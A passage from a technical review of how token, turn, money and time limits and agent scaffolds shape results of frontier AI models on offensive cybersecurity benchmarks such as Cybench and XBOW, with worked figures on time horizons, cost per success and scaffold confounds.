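where c is a constant and a is between about 0.7 and 1.0. A task that takes a person twice as long therefore needs between 1.6 and 2 times as many tokens.

Suppose that a is 1 and that a one-hour task needs 1 million tokens, an invented figure. With a cap of 2.5 million tokens, an agent could finish tasks of up to two and a half hours but would fail every longer task, however skilled it was. A cap of 50 million would raise that limit to 50 hours. Lowering a cap therefore doesn't reduce scores evenly across a test suite, because the longest tasks drop out first. For example, no model that AISI tested on its 20-hour range, The Last Ones, completed it with a budget below 30 million tokens.

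The relation is too loose to predict how many tokens an individual task will need. AISI reports considerable variation around the trend, and its own illustrations don't fit the formula well. In them, a one-minute task takes thousands of tokens and a one-hour task takes millions, a difference of about a thousand times. If a is 1, the difference should be 60 times. In May 2026, AISI also reported that GPT-5.5 had solved five of the suite's six longest tasks, each of eight hours or more, in every attempt under a cap of just 2.5 million tokens. The comparison can only include tasks that some agent solved, so if the hardest tasks need more tokens than anyone has allowed, the true relation could be steeper.

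Long tasks also make token use harder to interpret. Redwood Research's *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* (February 2026) separates spending more tokens on a larger task from putting more effort into a task of the same size. Suppose an agent spends $5 on a task that would cost $100 in human labour and $50 on one that would cost $1,000. It spends 5% of the human cost both times, so the extra money pays for a longer task. If it spent $50 on the first task, it would be using ten times the effort to improve its chances.

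Raising a cap from 2.5 to 50 million tokens gives long tasks the tokens they need and short tasks more room for mistakes. Redwood suggests plotting performance against spending as a share of human cost, which would help separate the two effects. The distinction matters for forecasts because if progress came mainly from extra effort per task, it would slow once agents cost as much as people. Redwood suspects that most progress in 2025 did not come from extra effort per task, but the curves in its argument are illustrative, not measured.

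### Time horizons under a small and a large cap

A time horizon turns results on tasks of different lengths into a single figure. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the method. Researchers first estimate how long each task takes a skilled person, usually by timing people who attempt it. They then fit a curve that predicts an agent's chance of success from the human time t. One common form is

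chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t / h)ᵏ)

where h is the 50% time horizon and k sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the chance is 50%. The 80% horizon is always shorter than the 50% horizon, and with k = 1 it is a quarter as long, so two horizons are comparable only at the same success rate.

A two-hour horizon refers to how long the tasks take people, not how long the agent works. Agents usually finish the tasks they can solve several times faster than people do. An agent's chance of success also varies across two-hour tasks, rather than being 50% on each. METR found that GPT-5 always solved about a third of tasks of roughly that length, never solved another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

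The token cap affects the horizon because AISI counts any success after the cap as a failure. AISI's follow-up puts the frontier 80% horizon for cyber tasks at about 2 hours with a cap of 2.5 million tokens and about 14 hours with 50 million. For one recent model, the same change raised the horizon from about 40 minutes to about 4 hours. In a separate study, Lyptus Research measured GPT-5.3 Codex's 50% horizon on offensive cyber tasks at 3.1 hours with 2 million tokens and 10.5 hours with 10 million, according to the technology news site The Decoder.

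The direction of the change is well supported, but the 14-hour figure is uncertain. The longest task in AISI's suite in May was 12 hours, so unless AISI had added longer tasks by July, 14 hours is an extrapolation beyond anything the models attempted. AISI had also said in May that success rates without the 2.5-million cap were too high for it to calculate horizons. Estimates can be very uncertain even within the range of the tasks. In January 2026, METR put Claude Opus 4.5's 50% horizon on software tasks at 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% confidence interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes.

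The token cap also changes how fast frontier models appear to improve. For models from the past year, AISI's fitted trend is about 60% steeper at 50 million tokens than at 2.5 million. The Decoder's article on AISI's follow-up gives the horizon's estimated doubling time as 67 to 91 days under the small cap and 40 to 50 days under the large one.

AISI's February 2026 estimate, which also used a 2.5-million cap, was 4.7 months, or about 143 days. The larger cap explains only part of the difference between 143 days and 40 to 50 days. The rest comes from fitting the trend to a more recent set of models, so comparing only those two figures would greatly overstate how much the cap contributed to the apparent acceleration.

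### One long attempt or several short ones

An evaluator who can use 50 million tokens on a task can allow one attempt of 50 million or five separate attempts of 10 million each. Researchers call the single long attempt serial use of compute and the separate attempts parallel use. A long attempt lets the agent build on what it has learned, while separate attempts let it start over, which helps if it tends to commit early to a bad idea.

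Two invented tasks show why neither is always better:

- The first task needs about 20 million tokens of connected work. Five attempts of 10 million all fail, and one attempt of 50 million can succeed.
- On the second, the agent picks the right idea 25% of the time, succeeds quickly if it does, and otherwise never recovers. One attempt succeeds 25% of the time however long it lasts. Five independent attempts give a 1 − 0.75⁵ chance of at least one success, or about 76%.

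McFadyen and colleagues compared one long attempt with ten attempts a tenth as long on their five benchmarks outside cybersecurity. At the largest budgets, splitting the token budget into ten attempts raised the average score by 28 percentage points on HealthBench and 19 on Humanity's Last Exam. It added only 3 to 6 points on the mathematics and software benchmarks, where the agent works in an environment that keeps its earlier results. Splitting helped newer models less, and Claude Opus 4.6 did worse with ten attempts than with one on FrontierMath and TerminalBench.

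These scores count a task as solved if any attempt succeeds. That suits hacking tasks, because an agent that obtains a flag can show that it has. It is less realistic for medical advice, because a patient with ten different answers still has to work out which is right.

The comparison didn't include the cyber tasks, so it doesn't show how best to divide AISI's 50 million tokens. Other results suggest that long attempts matter on those tasks. AISI made several attempts at each task, and for the 8% that needed more than 10 million tokens, none had succeeded by that point. A few new attempts limited to 10 million tokens each would probably have failed too. The same applies to The Last Ones, where no attempt under 30 million tokens reached the end.

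Jorgensen and colleagues give a general reason to treat the length of attempts separately from their number. Because the number of tokens needed for a given task varies little, an attempt that stops well short of the usual amount has a very small chance of success, and repeating it several times doesn't help much. They also found that 20 runs cut off at 1 million tokens were enough to tell successive generations of models apart, whereas the full evaluation needed five runs on each of 107 tasks, with 50 million tokens per run. But they found it hard to predict which new tasks a new model would solve, so evaluators still need the long runs to find that out.

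## Which limit should an evaluator set, and how high?

The right limit depends on the decision the result will inform. An evaluator judging how dangerous a new model could be needs a limit high enough that raising it further would add little to the score. Someone choosing a model for daily work needs to compare models at a price they would pay. The unit matters too, because limits in turns, tokens, money and time stop different models at different points in the same task.

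### What each limit counts

| Limit | What it counts | What distorts it | Which models it favours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turns | The model's responses or, in some studies, its tool calls | Several tool calls in one response | Models that do a lot in each response |
| Tokens | Text the model reads and writes, usually including text it reads again | Rereading, and different ways of splitting text into tokens | Models that write little and need few turns |
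| Money | Tokens multiplied by their prices | Caching and price changes | Models with cheap tokens |
| Time | Seconds from start to finish | Slow tools and busy servers | Models that respond quickly |

Researchers define a turn differently. AISI's *Setting Limits*, part of the documentation for its open-source testing framework Inspect, counts each model response as one turn, even if it contains several tool calls (requests to run a command or program). *OfficeTown* (2026) uses the same rule for agents outside cybersecurity. *Evaluating Frontier AI Agents as Autonomous Clinical Security Auditors* (2026) instead counts each tool call and its output as one turn. An agent that gives 20 responses with three tool calls each has used 20 turns under the first definition and 60 under the second. Inspect can also limit messages, and it would count at least 80 here, 20 from the model and 60 from the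 tools.

Token counts depend heavily on rereading. An agent usually sends the model its whole history at every turn, so the model reads the early parts of a run many times. If each turn adds d tokens and nothing shortens the history, the total that the model has read after n turns is

d + 2d + … + nd = d × n(n + 1) / 2

Suppose two agents each build up a history of 200,000 tokens. One takes 100 turns of 2,000 tokens and reads about 10.1 million tokens in total. The other takes 20 turns of 10,000 tokens and reads 2.1 million. A cap of 2.5 million tokens read would stop the first agent around turn 50 and let the second finish, although both produce the same amount of text.

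An evaluator can reduce this effect by counting only output tokens or by weighting tokens by type. *Agent in a Bottle* (2026) counts each output token as two tokens and each token reread from a cache as a tenth of one. But the amount of text in a token varies between models. Anthropic warns that Claude Opus 4.7 splits the same input into up to 1.35 times as many tokens as its predecessor, so a fixed cap may hold about a quarter less text for the newer model.

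*How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?* (2026) reports that the same number of tokens can cost very different amounts, so limits set in money are harder to compare than they look. One reason is caching, in which a provider stores text it has already processed and charges less when the model reads it again. For GPT-5.5, OpenAI charges $5 per million input tokens, $0.50 per million cached input tokens and $30 per million output tokens. An attempt with 2 million input tokens and 50,000 output tokens would cost $11.50 without caching, but $3.40 if 90% of the input came from the cache. Under a $5 cap, only the cached attempt would finish. *Don't Break the Cache* (2026) measured savings from 41% for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 79% for Claude Sonnet 4.5, so under a cost cap, a caching fault would lower some models' scores more than others.

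Prices also change, sometimes within months. DeepSeek first charged $3.48 per million output tokens for its V4 Pro model. It then made a promotional price of $0.87 permanent, according to Engadget's *DeepSeek permanently reduces the price of its flagship V4 model*. In August 2026 it raised the price to $3.96 at peak hours (Rai, 2026, *DeepSeek increases prices for AI services by multiple times*). The off-peak rates in DeepSeek's *Models & Pricing* are half the peak rates, so an hour of testing that starts at 05:00 UTC on a Tuesday costs half as much as the same work started at 06:00.

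The scaffold also affects the cost. Lu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Where Do the Tokens Go?*, ran DeepSeek V4 Pro once on each of ten tasks that required finding flaws in real software. With the OpenCode scaffold, the ten runs cost $8.58 in total and all succeeded. With the Cybench scaffold, they cost $49.34 and five succeeded. A dollar cap therefore tests a model and its scaffold together.

A time limit is the most exposed to things outside the model. A network scan can take minutes while the model does nothing, and a busy provider can make the agent wait. Inspect can leave out time spent waiting for the provider, but it still counts a slow command as work. Even without unusual delays, time and tokens can put models in different orders. *GateTruth* (2026) reports these medians for agents on eight chip-design tasks:

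| Model | Tokens | Seconds | Tool calls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku | 207,686 | 112 | 28 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 200,891 | 656 | 34.5 |
| GPT-5 | 155,432 | 417 | 24.5 |
| Claude Sonnet | 145,978 | 166 | 23 |

Of these four models, Haiku used the most tokens but took the least time, so a tight token cap would have disadvantaged it most. A tight time limit would have disadvantaged Gemini most. These figures come from another field, but nothing about hacking tasks would make both limits disadvantage the same model.

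There is therefore no general rate for converting one kind of limit into another. McFadyen and colleagues converted other evaluators' turn and time limits into tokens by measuring how many tokens their own agents had used when those limits would have applied, so a more verbose model would have produced different figures.

Evaluators usually set several limits at once, and an attempt ends when it reaches any one of them. It makes sense to choose one main limit and set the others high enough to catch only runaway attempts. In the clinical security study, for example, the cap was 40 turns, but Claude never used more than nine and GPT-4.1 never more than 28, so the cap had no effect on the scores. Limits can also be inexact. The GateTruth software checks its limits between calls to the model or a tool, so one long call can take an attempt past the cap.

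### Cybench under two dollar caps

*Beyond Success Rate* (Kassianik, Nelson and Singer, 2026) used money as the main limit and compared models at different caps. Each model attempted 39 Cybench challenges three times each, for a total of 117 attempts. Most models could spend up to $2.10 per attempt. The scaffold provided command-line and Python tools, compacted long histories and accepted up to three flag submissions. The agents weren't told how much money they had.

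The researchers then replayed the completed runs under a lower cap. They went through the record of each attempt, added up its spending and changed a success to a failure if the total had passed $0.80 before the agent finished. The gain is the difference between the original and replayed scores:

| Model | Success at $0.80 | Success at original cap | Gain, percentage points | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
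| Claude Opus 4.8 | 55.6% | 74.4% | 18.8 | 10.3 to 29.1 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 76.1% | 86.3% | 10.3 | 4.3 to 17.1 |
| GPT-5.5 | 91.5% | 94.0% | 2.6 | 0.0 to 6.0 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 43.9% | 43.9% | 0.0 | not informative |

Kassianik and colleagues calculated the intervals by repeatedly drawing a new set of challenges at random from the original ones, with duplicates allowed, and recalculating the gain each time. The intervals show how much the result depends on which challenges are in the set. The gains for Opus 4.8 and V4 Flash are clearly above zero, but their intervals overlap, so it is less certain that Opus benefits more.

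Cybench was too easy to show what GPT-5.5 could do with a larger budget, so its small gain doesn't mean that it uses money poorly. It had failed only ten attempts at $0.80. The higher cap turned three of them into successes, and the other seven were refusals, which no budget would have fixed.

V4 Pro's zero is even less informative. Its original cap was $0.75, so no attempt could succeed after spending $0.80, and the replay had no successes to remove. A replay can only show gains between the lower cap and the original one. If an evaluator sets the original cap low, a later replay will show no benefit from a larger budget, even if the model would have solved more tasks with one.

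The same runs show how much the choice of unit matters. V4 Flash made an average of 144.7 tool calls per attempt, about seven times as many as GPT-5.5's 20.6, but each call cost about a sixth as much. Their costs per attempt were therefore similar, at about $0.42 for V4 Flash and $0.36 for GPT-5.5 (total cost divided by 117 attempts). Most models had almost stopped improving by about 50 calls, whereas V4 Flash was still solving challenges after 800, so a limit of 50 calls would have prevented many of V4 Flash's successes while barely affecting GPT-5.5. Under either dollar cap, V4 Flash did better than Opus 4.8.

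Kassianik and colleagues also tested defence, using a public set of 31 scored questions about recorded attacks on a fictional company, which agents had to answer by searching security logs. The pattern across models differed from that in the hacking tests. Raising the cap from $0.80 added 2.6 percentage points for Opus 4.8, 6.9 for GPT-5.5 and nothing for V4 Flash. The researchers suggest that extra spending pays for more attempts in a hacking task, but in an investigation it often pays for more searches after the agent has already missed the important clue.

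This is plausible, but there is little evidence for a general difference between attack and defence. GPT-5.5 gained more on the defensive questions than on Cybench, but it had much less room to improve on Cybench. The defensive questions are also old and public, so a model may already know some of the answers and not need a larger budget to find them. Without tools, Opus 4.8 earned half of the available points from the questions alone.

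### What a replayed run can show

A replay compares an attempt with itself. Separate runs at two caps would differ partly by luck, since the agent might choose a good idea in one and a bad idea in the other. For example, Kassianik and colleagues ran V4 Flash on the defensive task once with a $2.10 cap and once with a $4.20 cap. The score was 0.9 percentage points higher with the higher cap, with an interval from −4.9 to 6.9, and that run cost less in total. This comparison is too noisy to show whether raising the cap had a small benefit or caused a small loss.

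However, a replay, like McFadyen and colleagues' capability curves, assumes that a smaller cap wouldn't have changed the agent's behaviour. That is reasonable for the Cybench agents, because they weren't told their budget. But a commercial user might tell the agent that it has $0.80, and the replay could then underestimate its success with that budget.

Replays also work best when success is easy to recognise, as when an agent has to submit a flag before the cap. With partial credit, the evaluator would have to grade the unfinished work as it stood at the cap. *OfficeTown* avoids this by giving zero to any run that hadn't ended within the smaller budget, so whatever the agent had achieved by then earns no credit.

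Because a replay can lower a cap but never raise it, evaluators who can afford it should set the original cap high.

### Cost per success

Success rates leave out how much an attacker would have to spend to get a result. Irregular's *When Success Rates Mislead* proposes a second measure:

cost per success = cost of all attempts / number of successes

If every attempt costs c on average and succeeds with probability p, the expected cost per success is c / p. In one of Irregular's cryptography challenges, a model succeeded in 1.7% of attempts at an average of $3.81 each, or $224 per success. In another challenge, which involved moving through a network and exploiting a known flaw, it succeeded in 4.16% of attempts at an average of $40.18 each, or $965 per success. Successful attempts on the second challenge cost $7.15 on average. Nearly all the money was spent on failed attempts, because they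 often continue to the cap while successful ones stop early.

Cost per success depends on where the evaluator sets the cap. In a hypothetical example, a model makes 100 attempts at a task. Ten succeed after spending $1 each, 30 after $2 each and ten after $5 each. The other 50 would never succeed.

| Cap per attempt | Total cost | Successes | Cost per success |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1 | $100 | 10 | $10.00 |
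| $2 | $190 | 40 | $4.75 |
| $5 | $370 | 50 | $7.40 |
| $10 | $620 | 50 | $12.40 |

As the cap rises, the cost per success falls at first, because a slightly higher cap lets many nearly finished attempts succeed. Later it rises, because most of the extra money goes to attempts that are stuck. AISI and Irregular found this pattern on difficult cyber challenges. The cost per success starts to rise when an additional success costs more than the average so far.

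AISI suggests that evaluators look for the lowest point on this curve to measure ability without overspending. In the example, that point is a $2 cap, where the model succeeds 40% of the time, but a $5 cap raises its success rate to 50%. The cap with the lowest cost per success makes sense for someone who can keep retrying, but it can hide ability that a safety evaluator needs to know about.

Kassianik and colleagues report cost per solved challenge, but their calculation needs a correction. For V4 Flash at $2.10, their results table divides a run cost of $48.88 by 33.7 solved challenges to get $1.45. The 33.7 is the average number solved in one repeat, whereas the cost appears to cover all three. Opus 4.8's row shows why. Its run cost is $94.58, but 39 attempts capped at $2.10 could cost only about $81.90. Using the successes from all three repeats gives a cost per success about a third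 of the published figure:

| V4 Flash cap | Cost of 117 attempts | Successes | Cost per success |
|---|---|---|---|
| $0.80 | $30.43 | 89 | $0.34 |
| $2.10 | $48.88 | 101 | $0.48 |

Raising the cap cost another $18.45 and produced 12 more successes, at about $1.54 each. The average cost per success rose because these 12 were much more expensive than the first 89.

The correction changes every model's figure by the same factor, so it doesn't alter their order, but the choice of cap does. Kassianik and colleagues call V4 Flash the most cost-efficient model, based on a comparison of V4 Flash with a $0.80 cap and GPT-5.5 with a $2.10 cap. When both have a $2.10 cap, GPT-5.5 is cheaper, at about $0.39 per success compared with $0.48 for V4 Flash.

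A model can also have a low cost per success and a very low success rate. GPT-5.6 Sol solved only 9.4% of the challenges but has the lowest cost per success in the table, because it refused nearly all the others before spending much. If a model never succeeds, the measure is undefined. Irregular wants evaluators to report how much they spent before giving up, because failure after $10,000 is much better evidence of inability than failure after $2.

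Irregular recommends the measure for attackers who have many possible targets, can retry freely and lose little when an attempt fails. The measure is less useful for an attack on one closely guarded system, where a failed attempt might alert the defenders or close the way in. The chance of success in the first few attempts matters more than the price in such an attack.

### The highest score or the score at a fixed cost

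AISI wants evaluators to measure the most a model can do. If success is still rising when the budget runs out, the score is only a lower bound, and a government that treats it as the model's limit will underestimate the risk. AISI adds that an attack that is too expensive today may become affordable as token prices fall. To decide how high the cap should be, AISI is trying to define a "minimum informative budget" by checking whether larger budgets still let a model solve harder tasks.

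Kassianik and colleagues accept that peak scores are useful for tracking what attackers could do, but object that these scores don't show which agent a security team should use. The team has to pay for every search and every step of reasoning on thousands of cases, and the model that scores highest with an unlimited budget may be a poor choice at $2 per case. The researchers therefore compare models at the same cost.

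From AISI's point of view, a fixed cost is a weak limit because a determined attacker has no reason to stop at $2.10. AISI's own attempts under its 50-million-token cap cost about $10 on average. A dollar cap can also become too low or too high as prices change. Kassianik and colleagues ran V4 Flash in May 2026, using average prices from three providers. DeepSeek's own output price more than quadrupled at peak hours in August. If all the prices used in the May run had risen fourfold, a $2.10 cap would buy only what $0.53 bought in May. The model would probably score below the 76% it achieved at $0.80, even though it was no less capable. Irregular recommends reporting token counts alongside dollar costs for this reason.

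An evaluator looking for a performance ceiling may not find one within reach. METR notes that the score at a plateau has no clear definition if performance never levels off, and performance on AISI's cyber tasks was still rising at 50 million tokens. In practice, a "ceiling" score is also a score at a fixed budget, only a much larger one, and the evaluator still has to justify stopping there. Irregular suggests basing the cutoff on what the relevant attackers could spend, with some allowance for attackers who use better agents than the evaluator does. This is more defensible than a round number of turns, although a criminal group's budget is hard to estimate precisely.

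A model that often reaches the token limit doesn't necessarily need a higher one. In *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026), a joint exercise by several national AI safety institutes, one unnamed model hit a 2.5-million-token limit in about 81% of its failed Cybench attempts, but doubling the limit barely changed its success rate. The other model hit the limit in only 19% of its failures, because it usually gave up much earlier. Both were older models with low Cybench scores, so the result doesn't contradict the gains that AISI found later. Evaluators should therefore check whether a larger budget produces more successes, rather than how many attempts run out.

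For a decision about releasing a model or adding safeguards, the high-budget score should come first, because the serious mistake would be to miss a dangerous ability. A company choosing an agent should compare candidates on its own kind of work, at the price it would pay, and add the costs that Kassianik and colleagues leave out, such as infrastructure and analysts' time. An agency worried about large numbers of poorly funded attackers needs the scores at low budgets and the cost per success on each task. McFadyen and colleagues make a similar distinction, treating results at high budgets as evidence about well-resourced attackers and results at low budgets as evidence about how accessible an ability is.

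An evaluator with enough money can serve all of these users with one set of long runs, by replaying them at lower caps. The company may still want a separate test in which the agent knows its budget, since the company would use the agent that way. If money is short, a few long runs on the hardest tasks will show more about the most an agent can do than many short runs on easy tasks, where a model like GPT-5.5 has almost nothing left to gain.

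## How much of a result comes from the model, and how much from the software around it?

The model and the software around it (the scaffold) both have a large effect, and it's often impossible to tell from published scores which one produced an improvement. In one controlled study on the XBOW tasks, three scaffolds running the same model differed by up to 17 percentage points, and two model upgrades in one scaffold raised its score by 25 points. The same study found that an ordinary coding assistant performs nearly as well as specialised hacking agents running the same model.

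### When the model and the scaffold change together

Researchers who design a new hacking agent often run it on a recent model and compare it with earlier agents that ran on other models. Dhakal, Neupane and Chaudhary (2026), in *Baselines Before Architecture*, point out that such a comparison can't show whether the gain came from the model or the software around it. For example, the web-hacking agent MAPTA scores higher on the XBOW tasks than another agent, AWE, but MAPTA ran on GPT-5 and AWE ran on Claude Sonnet 4. Statisticians call this a confound, meaning that two possible causes changed at once.

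Some real figures show how much a confound can hide. Deng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *What Makes a Good LLM Agent for Real-world Penetration Testing?*, ran five open-source agents on four models each. These are four of their results on XBOW:

| Agent | With GPT-4o | With GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| PentestGPT | 27% | 42% |
| VulnBot | 39% | 45% |

A paper that reported only PentestGPT with GPT-4o and VulnBot with GPT-5 would show a gain of 18 points. Changing the scaffold first adds 12 points, and changing the model afterwards adds 6. Changing the model first adds 15, which leaves only 3 for the scaffold. Both calculations are correct. VulnBot's design helped GPT-4o more than it helped GPT-5, so the scaffold's contribution has no single value. Statisticians call this an interaction:

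interaction = scaffold's gain with GPT-5 − scaffold's gain with GPT-4o = 3 − 12 = −9 points

If the interaction were zero, the order of the two changes wouldn't matter.

Researchers can avoid the confound by running one model in several scaffolds, which measures the scaffold's effect for that model, or several models in one scaffold, which measures the model's effect in that scaffold. A full grid does both but requires many attempts. For XBOW alone, Deng and colleagues' grid took 6,240 attempts (five agents × four models × 104 tasks × three trials).

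### One model in several scaffolds

Dhakal and colleagues tested three general-purpose command-line coding assistants: Codex, OpenCode and Pi. None was designed for hacking, but all can write programs, run commands and learn from the output. All three ran on GPT-5 with the same scoring rule and a cap of $0.75 per task, and each made two passes through the 104 XBOW tasks. The researchers planted a new random flag for every attempt so that the model couldn't succeed by remembering an old one.

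| Agent | Solved, first pass | Solved, second pass | Solved at least once | Solved both times | Average cost per pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Codex | 70 | 70 | 81 | 59 | $27.71 |
| OpenCode | 57 | 54 | 67 | 44 | $11.93 |
| Pi | 58 | 46 | 65 | 39 | $12.00 |

If Codex were no better than the others, gaps as large as those in the first pass would occur only about 2% of the time. The model was the same, so the difference comes from the scaffolds. Codex also cost more than twice as much per pass. All three agents had the same cap, but OpenCode and Pi stopped sooner, spending an average of $0.17 on a failed attempt compared with $0.51 for Codex. Codex and GPT-5 both come from OpenAI, so the order might change with another company's model.

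Mayoral-Vilches, Balassone and colleagues (2026) found a similar spread on Cybench. In *Towards Cybersecurity SuperIntelligence (CSI)*, they ran the model alias2-mini in five scaffolds on 33 tasks, with the same time limit for each task. Most of the researchers work for Alias Robotics, which developed the model.

| Scaffold | Tasks solved | Total cost |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 15 | $5,122 |
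| Codex | 15 | $1,713 |
| Mistral Vibe | 10 | $970 |
| GCAI | 10 | $1,279 |
| CAI | 7 | $727 |

Claude Code and Codex solved the same number of tasks, but one cost three times as much as the other. The scaffolds also brought their own limits. CAI stops after 100 turns or $10, whereas GCAI allows 300 turns, so this comparison of scaffolds is partly a comparison of budgets. (CAI's total comes to $22 per task, more than double its own cap, so the scaffold and the researchers apparently counted costs differently.)

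### What a specialised agent adds

A developer who claims that a new design improves hacking needs a baseline. The natural choice is a plain agent, meaning a general-purpose agent with the same model and no security-specific components. Palisade Research provided a precedent in *Hacking CTFs with Plain Agents* (Turtayev, Petrov and colleagues, 2024). A simple agent solved 95% of a reduced InterCode-CTF set, against 72% for an earlier, more elaborate agent, although the researchers allowed several attempts per task and used partly different models.

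Dhakal and colleagues chose Codex, the strongest of their three assistants, as the plain agent. They compared its scores with the published scores of MAPTA, which divides the work among specialised roles, and PentestGPT V2, which estimates how difficult each line of attack is and searches among the alternatives.

| Specialised agent | Model | Published score | Codex, average pass | Difference, percentage points | Codex, either of two passes |
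|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MAPTA | GPT-5 | 76.9% | 67.3% | 9.6 | 77.9% |
| PentestGPT V2 | GPT-5.2 | 85.0% | 79.8% | 5.2 | 88.5% |

The specialised agents score higher than Codex does on an average pass, but Codex reaches most of their score without their extra components. Two Codex passes combined (last column) score slightly higher than either specialised agent's published result. However, this gives Codex a second attempt, so the average pass is the better baseline.

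The differences are only rough estimates of what the specialised designs contribute. Dhakal and colleagues didn't run MAPTA or PentestGPT V2 themselves, and they had to repair about 40 of the 104 tasks, so the agents didn't face identical targets. The budgets also differed, but extra spending doesn't explain MAPTA's lead, because MAPTA cost $0.21 per task on average and Codex cost $0.27. For PentestGPT V2 with Claude Opus 4.5, Deng and colleagues report a peak of 91% and a mean of 89%. If their 85% with GPT-5.2 is also a peak, comparing it with Codex's average makes the design look slightly more useful than it is.

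The choice of plain agent matters even more. With GPT-5, OpenCode averaged 53.4% and Pi averaged 50%. MAPTA's advantage would have been 23.5 points over OpenCode or 26.9 over Pi, instead of 9.6. A developer could more than double a new design's apparent advantage by choosing a weak baseline, even with the same model. A fair test therefore needs a strong plain agent, run on the same copies of the tasks and with the same budget as the new design.

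### Newer models in the same scaffold

Dhakal and colleagues then kept Codex and changed the model:

| Model | Cap per task | Solved, first pass | Solved, second pass | Average | Solved at least once |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | $0.75 | 70 | 70 | 67.3% | 81 |
| GPT-5.2 | $1.50 | 84 | 82 | 79.8% | 92 |
| GPT-5.5 | $5.00 | 96 | 96 | 92.3% | 99 |

The spending cap rose with each model, so the table's results also reflect differences in the cap. To check how much the larger cap contributed, the researchers counted only the tasks that GPT-5.5 solved within the smaller caps. It solved 89 within $0.75 and 93 within $1.50. They don't specify whether these counts cover one pass or both. Either way, GPT-5.5 beats GPT-5 at $0.75, since GPT-5 solved 70 tasks in each pass and 81 across the two. Its advantage over GPT-5.2 at $1.50 is less certain, because it shrinks to one task if the 93 covers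 both passes.

GPT-5.5 in this plain scaffold also scored above PentestGPT V2's headline score of 91%. A ranking that listed only the agents' names would put a general coding assistant ahead of a specialised hacking agent, but the two ran on different models, so their scores can't be used to compare their designs.

Other studies that used a single scaffold have found wide gaps between models, as CTFExplorer did. In *Towards Effective Offensive Security LLM Agents* (2025), Shao, Rani and colleagues ran seven models in an agent called D-CIPHER on 50 university-level tasks. Success rates ranged from 8% for Llama 4 Maverick to 76% for Claude 4 Sonnet.

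### A general-purpose agent and three purpose-built ones

Bouchari, Boffa and colleagues (2026), in *Autonomous LLM Agents & CTFs*, combined both kinds of comparison on a smaller scale. They chose 30 of the XBOW tasks, covering 14 types of weakness, and solved each by hand so they could see where the agents went wrong. They built three agents. The simplest has only an executor, which does all the work. The second adds an evaluator, which can reject an action before it runs. The third also has a planner, which explores the target and writes a plan for the executor and evaluator.

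Each of these agents made three attempts per task, with a limit of 50 turns. For comparison, the researchers ran Claude Code, a general-purpose agent, once per task.

| Agent | Model | Tasks solved at least once | Successful attempts | Average cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Executor | GPT-4.1 | 9 of 30 | not given | $1.43 |
| Executor | GPT-5 | 19 of 30 | 45 of 90 | $0.90 |
| Executor and evaluator | GPT-5 | 19 of 30 | 50 of 90 | $0.64 |
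| Planner, executor and evaluator | GPT-5 | 19 of 30 | 53 of 90 | $0.59 |
| Claude Code | Claude Opus 4.5 | 19 of 30 | 19 of 30 | $1.26 |

With the same executor, changing the model from GPT-4.1 to GPT-5 more than doubled the number of tasks solved. Adding an evaluator and a planner didn't raise that number, but it made success more consistent. The full version solved 16 tasks in all three attempts, compared with 12 for the executor alone. It cost about a third less but took 15 minutes on average instead of under six.

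Claude Code solved 19 of 30 tasks with one attempt at each. Bouchari and colleagues describe this as comparable to their own agents' 19, but those agents had three attempts at each task. On single attempts, Claude Code solved 63% and the three GPT-5 agents solved 50%, 56% and 59%. With only 30 tasks, a four-point lead over the best of them could easily be luck. Even a larger lead wouldn't show that Claude Code is the better scaffold, because it also ran on a different model.

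The best agents all solved 19 of the 30 tasks and tended to fail on the same types of task. The researchers conclude that language models have fundamental limits in security reasoning, whatever the architecture. Their own analysis suggests another explanation for some of the failures. Three tasks involved cross-site scripting, a flaw that lets an attacker's code run in a visitor's browser, and none of the agents had a browser to test with. In the study by Dhakal and colleagues, Codex with GPT-5 solved 72% of the 23 XBOW cross-site scripting tasks. Codex had no built-in browser tool either, so the missing browser may not be the whole explanation, and the three selected tasks may have been unusually hard. But the same model did much better in another setup, so it is risky to treat 19 out of 30 as a limit of the model.

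*Life After Benchmark Saturation* (2026), a case study outside cybersecurity, finds that a scaffold restricts which routes to a solution are open, while the model determines how well the agent uses them. It concludes that the two effects are "not cleanly separable".

The 50-turn limit also affected the three architectures differently. Successful attempts took about 11 turns on average in all three. When the executor alone failed, it often used all 50 turns because it pursued one plausible but irrelevant idea after another. The version with a planner usually gave up after about 40 turns. A higher limit would therefore mostly have given extra turns to the executor alone.

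### One turn limit for four models

A turn limit can also favour some models over others in the same scaffold. In *How Reliable Are AI Attackers Against a Fixed Vulnerable Target?*, Erdem (2026) ran four models 100 times each against a machine with three deliberately weak services. Each run had a limit of 25 turns, and full exploitation meant breaking into all three services.

| Result of 100 runs | Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-4o-mini | Qwen2.5-Coder 14B |
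|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full exploitation | 85 | 61 | 56 | 25 |
| Failed after provider errors | 0 | 39 | 0 | 0 |
| Stopped too early | 8 | 0 | 21 | 72 |
| Ran out of turns | 7 | 0 | 23 | 3 |

Each model had its own typical way of failing. Qwen usually declared the job finished after breaking into one or two services. GPT-4o-mini instead kept going until it ran out of turns in 72 runs. It had already broken into every service in 49 of those runs, but in the other 23 some services remained.

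These counts limit how much a higher turn limit could have helped. If every run that ran out of turns had succeeded with more, GPT-4o-mini would have risen from 56 successful runs to 79, Gemini from 85 to 92 and Qwen from 25 to 28. Claude would have stayed at 61. So GPT-4o-mini could have finished well ahead of Claude instead of slightly behind, with no change to either model. Some of GPT-4o-mini's 23 unfinished runs would probably have failed anyway, but it needed only six of them to succeed to overtake Claude.

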